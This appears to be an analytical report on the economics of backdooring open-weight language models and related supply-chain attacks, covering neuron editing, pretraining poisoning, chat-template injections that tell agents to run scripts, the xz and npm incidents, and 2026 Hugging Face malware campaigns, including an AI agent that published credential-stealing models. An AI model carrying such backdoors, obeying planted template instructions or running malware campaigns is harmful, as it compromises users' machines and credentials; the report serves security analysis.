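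In at least one case, an agent has contributed an idea as well as labour. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, describes a method from Microsoft that rewrites fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that each react to some pattern in the input. Claude Code, running the older Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea on its own in February 2026. In an 8-billion-parameter model built for agent work, altering seven neurons made the model issue the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the test cases that contained the trigger, and in none of the harmless ones. On a 27-billion-parameter model, one version of the method succeeded in only 51% of cases, or 84% when the researchers used about a hundred times as many examples. They still describe the larger model as equally vulnerable.

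### When direct editing fails

Editing weights directly is quick when it works, but less dependable than fine-tuning. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes Neural Sentinel, a project that tried direct editing on 18 models. A conventional program chose the edits by calculating which small changes would bring the output closer to the target. The program took 332 seconds to make Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion parameters, produce a short marker after the trigger. It changed about 0.0002% of the model's weights, or a few thousand numbers.

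A more useful behaviour, producing a longer text formatted as a tool request, was harder to plant. The program failed to plant it in Phi-2 after 10,000 steps and 67 minutes. The paper compares both targets on ten models, and only three reproduced the longer text exactly. For two of these, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, planting it took about two and a half to three times as long as planting the short marker. In the main runs, only 8 of the 18 models produced the short marker, and three more did so with a different trigger or larger edits.

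The paper's caveats apply to both the successes and the failures. Most settings got a single run, and some runs on the remaining models were incomplete, so a failure doesn't prove that a model is resistant. The finding that Phi-2 otherwise behaved as before rests on eight fixed prompts. No test showed a command being carried out, and the surrounding software can refuse a request even if the model formats it correctly.

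Comparing these results with Mada's suggests that resistance depends more on the attack method than on the model. The Qwen2.5 models that Neural Sentinel tried did not produce the marker, but Mada backdoored a larger coding model from the same family by ordinary fine-tuning. Neural Sentinel's attack worked on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b only with larger edits, while Mada did not report any trouble with the larger gpt-oss model.

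Compression is another obstacle to reaching many potential victims, since laptop users mostly run quantised copies. Dabholkar and colleagues compressed six of their altered models in two ways, and only one kept both its backdoor and its normal behaviour under both methods. In most of the others, compression disabled the backdoor but also ruined answers to harmless inputs, although the unaltered originals still worked after the same compression. In Neural Sentinel's tests, a simulated 4-bit compression removed the marker from all three models that had produced it beforehand. Neither project converted its models to GGUF, so the results might differ in that format. Either way, an attacker targeting laptop users would also have to test the compressed version, which adds labour.

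### Poisoning a model before its release

An attacker can avoid having to distribute a tampered model by getting the original developer to plant the backdoor through the training text. Much of that text comes from the web, where anyone can put up a page.

Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. One hundred documents did not reliably work on any model, but 250 worked reliably on every size.

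Surprisingly, larger models did not need more poisoned documents. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text. Davies and Gal (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. If the required percentage were fixed, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would take more than 5,000 on the largest. Instead, 250 were enough, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

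With this route, the attacker pays only for writing the documents and getting them into the training text. The developer pays for the training and publishes the result under its own name, so the attacker does not need a trusted account or a convincing imitation. A popular model can also get millions of downloads, compared with perhaps 2,000 for a stranger's fine-tune.

But getting the poisoned documents into the training data is the hard part, because developers filter what they collect and may exclude them. Anthropic notes that this difficulty, not the number of documents needed, was already the main limit on attackers, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer.

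Poisoning web pages also gives the attacker less control. Mada could test a model, find a fault in the training data and try again the same day. Someone who poisons web pages may have to wait months for a model to be released, doesn't know which model will be trained on them and can't fix a trigger that doesn't work. The developer's later training may also weaken or remove the backdoor. In the 250-document study, 50 to 100 examples that taught a model to ignore the trigger weakened the backdoor considerably, and 2,000 almost eliminated it. Developers normally use far more examples than that in safety training, though few would contain the attacker's trigger.

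Gibberish is also of limited use to an attacker, since it can make a model fail but can't rob its users. Anthropic was unsure whether a few hundred documents would be enough to cause more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) later planted a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's commands. Zhang trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then turned them into agents using clean data, so the backdoor had to survive the second stage. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor worked in about 92% of cases on the largest model, and the success rate rose with model size.

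For a developer that trains on 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), that 0.1% share would be 10 billion tokens, about 24,000 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. The backdoor still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, which would be 50 million tokens. The real requirement could be much lower if success here also depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, but we can't tell from Zhang's percentages whether it does.

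A dishonest developer, or an employee with access to the weights, could have both the reach of an official release and Mada's control over the result. The price of a graphics processor hardly matters to such a person, since the employer already owns thousands.

### What each price covers

| Test | Parameters | Cost of computing or AI agent | Time | Skill | Behaviour shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
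| AISLE's coding models | 8 to 117 billion | About $30 | 14 minutes to a few hours of training | Fine-tuning, and judging repairs to kernel code | Harmless extra line in kernel repairs |
| Paxton-Fear's test | One open-weight model | Under $100 | About an hour | Security researcher | Remote code execution |
| ProjectDiscovery's test | 7 billion | Under $50 | – | Security company | Theft of credentials through a coding agent |
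| AI agents editing vision-language models | 0.9 to 4.3 billion | $10 to $29 in fees, plus a processor | 58 to 142 minutes for screening models | Agent makes the edits; researchers built the software around it | Unsafe images pass as safe; false answers about documents |
| Neural Sentinel on Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | One processor; no price given | 332 seconds | Research programming | Short marker |
| 250 poisoned documents | 0.6 to 13 billion | Developer pays for training | Until the developer releases the model | Getting documents into the training text | Gibberish |

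The prices are for different things. The best-documented backdoor in a coding model is Mada's, which is harmless, while the evidence for remote code execution and stolen credentials at under $100 comes from brief second-hand accounts. Together, they don't establish that $30 buys a reliable way to steal from programmers. Every row with a price does support the more modest conclusion that the cost of computing is no longer much of an obstacle to anyone with the skill.

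For the imaginary attacker with 2,000 downloads and total costs of $1,600, replacing the $100 computing bill with Mada's $30 lowers the break-even value only from 80 cents to 76.5 cents per download. If an agent also cut the 20 hours of skilled work to two, the break-even value would fall to 31.5 cents. The attack earns 25 cents per download, so the attacker would still lose money, but the loss would shrink from $1,100 to $130. Of the remaining $630 in costs, $300 would be for the trusted account and $200 would be the expected penalty.

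## The xz and npm attacks: the price of trust and the yield of reach

The imaginary attacker's $300 for a trusted account is an invented figure. People who attack ordinary open-source software need the same kind of trust, and we can roughly estimate its price from two of their attacks. In the xz attack, somebody worked on a compression program for more than two years before planting a backdoor in it. In the npm attack, attackers tricked a programmer into giving up his login, spent about two hours in control of software with billions of weekly downloads, and reportedly stole about $20.

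### Two years of useful work on xz

xz is a free program for compressing files, and Linux systems use it widely. On Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other versions of Linux, part of xz also ran inside the program that handles remote logins, so a backdoor in xz could let an outsider into the machine. Lasse Collin, who had designed the file format with others in the 2000s, looked after xz as an unpaid hobby.

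*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public e-mails and code records. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. The next spring, other accounts began complaining that Collin was too slow and should hand the project to somebody else. Their e-mail addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, so the accounts were probably fake. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. By the end of December 2022, 14 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan could add code without anyone's approval.

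Jia Tan then maintained xz for more than a year before adding the backdoor in February 2024, hidden in test files that nobody was likely to read closely. It would have let the attacker run any command on an affected machine without logging in. Within a week, another developer threatened the attack by proposing a change to Linux that would have cut the link between xz and the login program, apparently just to reduce clutter. The backdoor also caused errors on some systems, but Jia Tan fixed them and passed them off as an ordinary bug.

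Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor on 28 March, about five weeks after Jia Tan planted it. He found it by accident while looking into a delay, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. By then it was in test versions of Debian and Fedora. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* also lists Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux as distributing it. Some of these, including Arch, did not connect xz to the login program, so the backdoor could not work there as intended.

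Nobody knows what the operation cost, but the public record allows a rough estimate. A course blog at the University of Calgary counts 404 commits (recorded changes to the code) by Jia Tan as co-maintainer, totaling 48,000 lines. If each commit took two hours, including related e-mails, the work would have taken 808 hours and cost about $40,000 at the imaginary attacker's rate of $50 an hour. If instead one expert worked full time for all 29 months at $100 an hour, the cost would have been about $460,000.

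The low figure leaves out the contributions before 2023, the fake accounts and the writing of the backdoor, which took unusual skill. The high one is probably too high, because 404 commits in about 15 months is less than one a day. Both figures cover only the attempt that gained access. Two open-source foundations warned soon afterwards that similar takeover attempts had targeted JavaScript projects, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*. If only one attempt in three gains access, each success costs three times as much.

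*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* compares the two years of social engineering for xz with the 332 seconds it took to plant a marker in Phi-2, and describes the comparison as illustrative. The comparison is easy to misread because Jia Tan spent the two years getting into a position to distribute altered software, while the 332 seconds cover only altering the model.

### Billions of downloads and about $20

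JavaScript programmers get much of their code from npm, a public registry of reusable pieces of software called packages. Packages often depend on other packages, so a company can rely on code by people it has never heard of. One of them is Josh Junon, known online as Qix. On 8 September 2025 attackers tricked him into logging in to an imitation of npm's website. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that they had apparently registered the fake site's address only two days before e-mailing him. After he logged in, they changed the e-mail address on his account, which temporarily locked him out.

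The attackers published malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had about 2.6 billion downloads a week, according to the security company Aikido. The malicious versions were available for about two hours. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) estimates that 99% of cloud environments already contained at least one of the packages, and that the malicious code reached at least 10% of cloud environments in that time.

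The code was meant to steal cryptocurrency. If a website included it, it ran in visitors' browsers and, when a visitor made a payment, replaced the recipient's address with one of the attackers'. The Defiant reported that an early count by the Security Alliance, a group of cryptocurrency security specialists, found thefts of about 5 cents' worth of ether and $20 of a minor coin. Wiz also described the reported thefts as minimal.

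If downloads were spread evenly over the week, about 31 million took place in the two hours, though many would have been of older, clean versions. Even if only a tenth were malicious, the attackers made about $6.50 per million malicious downloads, less than the $8 per million e-mails that Storm's pharmacy spam brought in.

The attackers could easily collect the money, because the payments would have gone straight to their own accounts without a bank. They earned so little because a download led to a theft only after many further steps. Somebody had to build a website with the new version and publish it before noticing the problem. The site also had to send the package to visitors' browsers, since code that stayed on the company's server put nobody's payments at risk. A visitor then had to make a cryptocurrency payment on that site and approve it without spotting the wrong address. In the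 profit formula, D was enormous, but a × g, the share of downloads that led to a theft, was almost zero.

A different target or different malicious code could have changed the result. The CHAINS project at KTH, a Swedish university, lists attacks on cryptocurrency software that did drain users' funds. In one, many applications automatically fetched a malicious version of a component. Packages used by payment applications have fewer downloads than Junon's, but far more of their users make payments. The attackers who reached a tenth of cloud environments could also have looked for passwords there instead of waiting for somebody to pay.

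As with spam, other people lost much more than the attackers gained. Wiz compares the incident to a denial-of-service attack on the whole industry, because companies spent countless hours checking whether they had the bad versions. If 10,000 companies each spent one hour checking, at $50 an hour, the total was $500,000.

### Stealing credentials instead

Attackers in 2026 went after passwords and access keys, which almost every developer has. On 31 March, two malicious versions of axios, a package that programs use to exchange data over the web, appeared on npm. Axios has over 70 million downloads a week, according to Microsoft (2026). The malicious versions fetched a program that gave the attackers remote control of the computer. They stayed online for about three hours, according to CipherWatch's *DPRK's Sapphire Sleet Backdoors Axios npm Package* (2026), long enough for perhaps 1.2 million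 downloads. That is a small fraction of the September figure, but an infected computer could be useful to the attackers even if its owner had never used cryptocurrency.

One group may have carried out both the axios attack and the September 2025 attack. Microsoft and Google had each attributed the axios attack to North Korean hackers, The Record reported. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, links the same group to the September 2025 attack with medium confidence. It adds a third case from March 2025, a malicious file in a little-used package called typo-crypto, which was probably a trial run. If that is right, the $20 was one result in a series of experiments, and the group could learn from it. AWS considers the group financially motivated but gives no figure for its earnings.

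Some of the 2026 campaigns also spread by themselves. Microsoft (2026) found that malware in packages belonging to the software company Red Hat stole login keys, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from developers' machines. On the automated systems that build software, it collected more credentials and used them to publish more poisoned packages with forged records of their origin. Microsoft also reports that a related worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, got into more than 400 packages from unrelated publishers.

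AWS describes legitimacy as an asset that attackers use once, when it gives them the most access. A worm gets around this limit because, once the attacker has the first account, every infected maintainer may supply another trusted account at almost no extra cost. The same could happen on a model hub if the stolen credentials include the keys that developers use to upload models.

An attacker can also profit without reaching any users. AWS reported finding more than 150,000 malicious npm packages in a single "token-farming" campaign, a scheme for collecting cryptocurrency rewards by publishing packages. The scheme didn't require anyone to install them, so the number of malicious uploads to a registry can be a poor measure of the number of victims.

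### What fake popularity costs

Anyone can buy signs of popularity. On GitHub, the largest site for publishing code, users give projects stars, and programmers often look at the number of stars when choosing software. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found sellers charging $0.10 to $2.00 per star, some with instant delivery. A thousand stars would therefore cost $100 to $2,000.

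To measure the market for fake GitHub stars, researchers searched public GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns: accounts that starred a single project and then went quiet, and groups of accounts that starred the same projects within the same short periods. They found about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them. Some of these suspicions must be wrong, because honest users sometimes behave in these ways too. But 90% of those projects had disappeared by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars.

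Most of the vanished projects had names that promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably malware. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects appeared in the researchers' incomplete archive of GitHub's list of trending projects. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the effect of fake stars became slightly negative. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used fake stars to win control of an existing project, which Jia Tan did by other means.

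These correlations can't show whether the stars themselves attracted anyone, because people who buy stars may also make worse software. Shen and Sood (2026) tested this in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*. They picked 100 of 622 new Python packages at random. Acquaintances starred all 100, and 25 also got 50 bought stars each. Three months later, the stars had made no detectable difference to downloads. In a second experiment, they used a script to raise other packages' download counts from about 20 to 100, again with no detectable effect.

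The doses were small, though, and Shen and Sood acknowledge that larger ones might work. An experiment this small would also miss the rare success that matters most to a spy, which is a single important organisation installing the package. The results still suggest that spending $5 on stars is unlikely to make an unknown upload popular.

In May 2026, somebody apparently used fake engagement on a much larger scale to promote a malicious copy of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face. The copy reached first place among the hub's trending repositories, and it had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. At the lowest GitHub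 price, 667 likes would cost $67, although likes on a model hub may be priced differently. The downloads could cost almost nothing, because a script can request the same file repeatedly.

The inflated numbers may have helped in two ways. They could reassure visitors who had already found the repository, and they could put it on the trending list, where people who weren't looking for it would see it. Shen and Sood tested the first effect, but their experiment used too few stars to get a project onto GitHub's trending list. This case shows that an attacker could cheaply reach the top of a hub, but not how many people that position persuaded, because the real number of victims on Hugging Face is unknown.

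### Three ways to be trusted

An attacker can earn trust slowly, take over an account that people already trust, or imitate a known name. The best-documented attacks differ widely in how much they cost the attacker and how far they reached.

| | Time before the attack | Money | Discovery | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning trust (xz) | 28 months | $40,000 to $460,000, estimated | By accident, about five weeks after planting | Mainly test versions of Linux; far more if nobody had noticed |
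| Taking over an account (npm, September 2025) | Days | About $1,000, if it took 20 hours of work | Within about two hours | At least 10% of cloud environments |
| Imitating a name (OpenAI model copy) | Probably days | Perhaps $67 for likes, plus a few hours of work | Soon after it reached first place | 244,000 counted downloads, mostly fake; real number unknown |

The $1,000 figure that makes the takeover look like the best bargain is a guess, and it covers only a successful attempt. An attacker may have to approach many maintainers before one makes a mistake, and those with the most downloads have reason to be the most careful. Imitation depends less on luck, because if a hub removes one copy, the attacker can upload another under a different name the next day, though without the first one's downloads.

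Earning trust doesn't always take as long as it did with xz. AWS has seen attackers publish a useful package, maintain it for weeks or months until other software depends on it, and only then turn it malicious. This is closer to what a stranger on a model hub would do. A repackager who reliably compresses new models within hours of their release provides a useful service, and can build a following without asking any maintainer for access.

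Tampered weights from a hijacked model account would also spread more slowly than code from a hijacked npm account. Many companies' systems automatically fetch the newest version of a package, which is how the September code spread so far in two hours. Someone who has saved a model file usually keeps using it until they choose another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 3 million downloads a month, averages only about 8,000 every two hours. A backdoor in the weights might last longer than two hours, since nobody can find it by reading the file. But developers seldom replace the weights of a finished model, so an unexplained new version could attract attention by itself.

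### What stays expensive

Cheaper weight editing doesn't lower any of the costs in the table. Suppose an attacker earns trust as slowly as Jia Tan did and then publishes a model that brings in 25 cents per download, as in the worked example. Recovering $40,000 in labour costs would take 160,000 downloads, and recovering $460,000 would take more than 1.8 million. Spending $100 on the backdoor instead of $30 would add 280 downloads to the first figure.

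AI agents could make a much bigger difference, because most of what Jia Tan did was ordinary programming and correspondence. According to AWS, attackers can already generate good code, convincing documentation, plausible change histories and fake maintainers. If an agent could produce each of the 404 commits for $10 in fees, the work would cost about $4,000 instead of $40,000, and 16,000 downloads would pay for it. One person could also run dozens of such identities at once. A failed attempt would then cost little, and an attacker wouldn't have to spend two years on a single project that might drop its link to the login program a week later.

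Agents can't shorten the waiting as easily. Collin took 14 months to give Jia Tan the right to change the code. He spent much of that time deciding whether he could rely on the person, and more contributions might not have sped that up. An attacker can buy an old account instead, at whatever price its owner asks. Shen and Sood also point out that a signal loses its value once people know it is easy to fake. If agents flood open-source projects with competent contributions, maintainers may ask for other evidence, such as a video call or an introduction from someone they know. Both attackers and many honest newcomers would find that harder to supply.

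Agents may make it easier for attackers to gain trust, especially on the downloading side. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. AWS warns that attackers can register those names and wait for a person or agent to follow the recommendation. The attacker then needs neither a reputation nor a famous name to copy, because the user already trusts the assistant. The journal version of *Social Proof is in the Pudding* likewise suggests that faked popularity may work better where agents choose the software and people check less. An agent that picks models for its user could make the same mistakes, faster and on a larger scale than any human downloader.

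## The Hugging Face campaigns of autumn 2026: what real attackers chose

Researchers documented five malicious campaigns on Hugging Face between September and early December 2026. Experiments in July had shown that putting a backdoor in a model's weights costs about $30 in computing, but none of the reports on these campaigns describes such a backdoor. Two attackers rewrote chat templates. The other three used the site to spread ordinary malware, mostly without supplying a working model.

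### Five models in 3.27 million

Düzgün found the two template attackers on 26 November by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 226,000 of these contained GGUF files, and *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the scan read 572,184 chat templates. Five GGUF models were malicious, or about one in every 45,000 repositories with such files. Their publishers advertised all five as uncensored models, which people expect to get from strangers.

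Two of the five came from a new account called Mir2k, which opened 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were left empty and named after models that developers were expected to release, so people searching for a new model on its release day might have found these first. The two real models went up on 22 and 24 November with a Windows trojan attached but clean templates. On 26 November the account's owner rewrote both templates twice in about nine hours, so that the models would output a request for the user to run a command that started the trojan.

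The trojan gave the attacker several ways to make money from one victim. According to KIberblick, it collected passwords saved in web browsers and looked for two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle, using the victim's processor to earn coins for the attacker.

An account called timdedid published the other three, which were identical copies of a small Qwen model aimed at security professionals. If a user's message contained one very common phrase, the template inserted an instruction for any AI agent that could run commands to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

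By 27 November, Mir2k's two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads, and timdedid's three had 482 between them, for a total of 2,428. The counters kept rising until Hugging Face disabled the repositories, and Faisal reports a total of 2,807 on 28 November. Nobody has established how many computers the attackers infected, if any.

The number of victims is probably far smaller than the number of downloads. People who downloaded Mir2k's models before 26 November got the trojan without the request that would start it, and loading the file did nothing by itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that a third of Mir2k's 1,946 downloads came after that date, a quarter of those led to somebody using the model on Windows, and one in 20 of those users ran the command. Mir2k would then have infected about eight computers. timdedid's attack could work only if the user had given an agent permission to run commands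 and a model with only 1.7 billion parameters followed the hidden instruction correctly.

Düzgün's scanner reads templates and looks for data that doesn't belong in a model file, without running anything. Neither check can reveal a backdoor in the weights, because a model like Mada's can have an ordinary template and a normal file. Any number of such models could have been among the 3.27 million. The scan also ran on a single day, so it missed whatever Hugging Face had already removed.

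Other counts of malicious models differ widely. *Canary*, an audit of chat templates in 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious ones, nearly six times the rate that Düzgün found. It counts any template that secretly changes what a model says, including by suppressing content, so some of the 24 may not have been meant to steal anything. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a company that scans the hub's models, had flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is about 10,000 times Düzgün's five, but suspicious files are often not attacks.

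### Fake Qwen2 models that earned $5,000

The campaign with the most downloads began in September. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories belonging to seven accounts, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026). The attacker presented them as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, apparently to reach people who run models on servers with graphics processors. Some models come with their own code, which runs only if the user allows it. Anyone who allowed it here started the attacker's program before any model loaded.

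The most downloaded repository contained only a cryptocurrency miner and no model. The program removed any rival miners from the machine, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the repository. It had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and all 31 repositories together had more than 32,000.

Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts involved, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face later blocked the most popular one, but a copy under another account was still available when Antipov wrote about the case at the end of October.

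This is the only one of the five campaigns with a known income. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, or about 16 cents per download. At that rate, a million downloads would bring in $160,000, whereas the attackers who hijacked npm packages in September 2025 made perhaps $6.50 per million malicious downloads. Mining doesn't require a buyer, a bank or a payment from a visitor. In the profit formula, g is close to 100%, because the program starts mining on every machine whose owner lets it run.

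The 16 cents is a rough figure because many of the downloads may have been automated, and the wallet may also have received coins from machines that the attacker infected in other ways. The researchers saw nine machines, apparently in one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. One download can therefore give an attacker several powerful machines, but a program that takes over their processors is easy to notice.

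Whether $5,000 was a profit depends mostly on the cost of labour. At the imaginary attacker's rate of $50 an hour, that sum would pay for 100 hours of work. Writing the mining program and filling 31 repositories with near-copies of it might well have taken less than that.

### An AI agent that stole its own keys

On 24 November the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing a malicious model. According to ThreatRoundup, a new account published a supposed Llama model containing a program that steals credentials. Fourteen seconds later, the agent tested its own upload, and the program ran on the machine where it had been made. The program posted what it stole to Hugging Face, where JFrog could read it.

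The stolen data included the agent's task list, its key for paid AI services and a database password. JFrog used these to identify the agent as ARTEX, a system built to carry out attacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent was also operating a phishing server, which imitates a real website to collect logins. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

After its mistake, the agent uploaded nine faulty repositories to test how a common tool loads models. Five hours after the first attempt, it published another fake model under a new account name. This one had no weights and drew no warning from the hub, and it seems to have been meant for the servers of one company or service. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen anything from anyone else.

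An agent that can write, publish, test and replace malware within five hours reduces the labour term L, much as agents did in the weight-editing experiments. In this campaign, the agent also made an error that exposed the whole operation. The operator lost an account that was easy to replace, but the error also gave researchers a way to connect the campaign to the phishing server. JFrog's report does not estimate what the agent's work cost.

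### Thousands of pages for game cheats

The largest campaign by number of pages had almost nothing to do with AI. On 1 December, JFrog reported 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces that advertised cheats and similar tools for computer games. Spaces are hosted pages that developers usually use to demonstrate AI programs, but they can also hold ordinary web pages. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub* (2026), these pages were linked to 1,559 GitHub repositories. JFrog followed one of them to a fake download site, where visitors who ran the supposed tool got a program that steals browser passwords and Steam and Roblox logins.

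The attackers had prepared for about two weeks. They registered 1,557 GitHub accounts in mid-November and used them to star one another's projects about 340,000 times, roughly 200 per project. Buying that many stars would have cost $34,000 at the lowest price that He and colleagues found. On Hugging Face they used 175 older accounts, some of which they had apparently hijacked.

Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*, traces at least three waves of attacks, the first on 25 November. GitHub removed about 500 repositories from a later wave and their accounts. The attackers then published a new network of repositories in 11 hours on the night of 29 November, about one every 30 seconds. Hugging Face blocked the pages that JFrog reported. At the start of December, nobody had confirmed that GitHub had removed the newest repositories, and the number of victims was unknown.

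Hugging Face was useful to these attackers because it offered free hosting at a well-known web address. People who want to cheat at a game are used to downloading programs from strangers, much like people who want an uncensored model.

### The five campaigns compared

| Campaign | Preparation | Time online | Downloads | Confirmed victims | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 models | Seven accounts, 31 repositories | Two waves, from September to late October | Over 32,000 | Nine machines seen mining; total unknown | Hubs removed accounts; attacker returned within days; one copy still up at the end of October |
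| Mir2k's trojan models | New account; templates changed two to four days after upload | Up to six days, the last two with the request to start the trojan | 1,946 by 27 November | None | Hugging Face disabled both by 28 November |
| timdedid's models for AI agents | Three copies of one small model | About a week | 482 by 27 November, plus 173 on Ollama | None | Hugging Face disabled all three by 28 November; Ollama copy still up on 29 November |
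| AI agent's fake models | New account, 13 repositories | Less than a day | Not reported | None except the agent itself | Hugging Face disabled all 13 the same day |
| Game cheats | 1,557 new GitHub accounts and 175 older Hugging Face accounts | Newest wave one or two days; first traces from 25 November | Not reported | None | Hugging Face blocked the pages; removal of GitHub's newest wave unconfirmed |

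"None" means that researchers have not confirmed any victims, which is weak evidence that there were none. Usually only the attackers know what their malware sent back. JFrog could check because the agent stored what it stole on a public hub.

### From PoisonGPT to ordinary malware

The best-known early demonstration of a fake model on Hugging Face did alter the weights. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon while otherwise behaving almost as before. The company called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

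Attackers have since copied the imitation, but no one has reported them copying the altered weights. According to The Next Web, the security companies JFrog and ReversingLabs each found models on the hub in 2024 with hidden backdoors, in the older sense of programs that let an outsider into a computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by halaali198, describes a fake model from March 2026 that also gave an attacker remote control. It had been online for three days when someone reported it to Hugging Face, which then removed it.

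The copy of an OpenAI model that topped the hub's trending repositories in May worked similarly. HiddenLayer found that the copy's publisher had reproduced OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers then found six more repositories with a similar program.

Mithril Security used a false answer about the Moon landing to show that a model could spread false information without anyone noticing. It was a good demonstration, but such an answer earns an attacker no money. The person who published the fake Qwen2 models didn't need them to work, let alone to give subtly wrong answers.

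### Why attackers left the weights alone

A template attack needs no training. Fogel and colleagues tried one on eighteen models, and it worked in four different programs for running them. It could make the models' answers less accurate, and it could make the models insert the attacker's chosen web address more than 80% of the time. The researchers rate the attack as cheap for the attacker and poisoning a model during training as not cheap, but they don't give prices for either.

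The same few lines work on so many models because they rely on the model following instructions, which developers want it to do. An attacker can reuse the lines on next month's popular model with little extra work, whereas Mada had to train and test a separate adapter for each model. At $50 an hour, avoiding even one hour of that work saves an attacker more than the $30 Mada spent on computing.

An attacker can also correct a template quickly. Mir2k's owner replaced both templates within hours of the first change, and the new version worked for users who had saved the model elsewhere on their computer. An attacker who finds a fault in altered weights has to go back to the training data, retrain the model and repeat the tests.

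Making money is easier too. Criminals have stolen passwords and emptied wallets for years, so they already have the tools and know where to sell what they take. In Mir2k's case, the model only had to get the user to run an ordinary trojan. An attacker whose coding model writes weak payment code still has to find out which shops use the code, break in and take something valuable. Template attacks can also fail to make money, as timdedid's may have done, but the attacker has wasted very little work.

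A backdoor in altered weights is harder to discover, since nobody can find it by reading the file. But the attackers in autumn 2026 seem to have had little need for that. Hugging Face's scans missed both the most popular fake Qwen2 model and the poisoned templates in Fogel and colleagues' study. An attacker whose cheap method already passes the scans, and who can open a new account after a takedown, has little reason to spend more on altering weights.

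Weight backdoors might also work against more careful targets. All five campaigns depended on someone carelessly running a stranger's code or a strange command, or giving an agent too much freedom. A programmer who does none of these things might still accept a faulty fix from a backdoored coding model. Attackers who want to reach such programmers, who may guard valuable systems, have more reason to do the extra work.

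### Unprofitable, undetected or not yet tried

In July, Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. The autumn campaigns don't change that. Criminals may have left weight backdoors alone because the backdoors aren't profitable, or because too few criminals have tried them. Criminals may also be using weight backdoors without anyone noticing.

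The lack of known cases is strong evidence only if someone would probably have found one. Suppose criminals had published ten backdoored models. If researchers had a 50% chance of discovering each one, the chance that all ten stayed secret would be about 0.1%. If they had a 5% chance, it would be about 60%. Hubs' scanners can't read weights, so 5% is probably closer to the truth for a well-made backdoor.

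But victims can discover an attack that scanners miss. If a coding model stole passwords from thousands of programmers, some of them would investigate, and they would all have used the same model. A large campaign would therefore probably not stay secret for long. A model that adds security weaknesses to code is harder to discover, because each weakness can pass for an honest mistake. A company that lost data through one might repair the code and keep using the model. A backdoor that responds only to one organisation's files is also harder to discover, because it might affect only one victim.

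Criminals may simply not have got round to backdooring weights yet, and the history of template attacks gives this view some support. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described poisoned templates in July 2025, and Düzgün found criminals using them 16 months later. The same delay after Mada's experiment would put the first criminal weight backdoor in November 2027. But one case is a poor basis for a forecast, and criminals could have used poisoned templates earlier without being caught. PoisonGPT had also made the idea of altering weights public more than three years before the autumn campaigns, so attackers who read security news had had plenty of time to try it, although they would have needed more skill before 2026.

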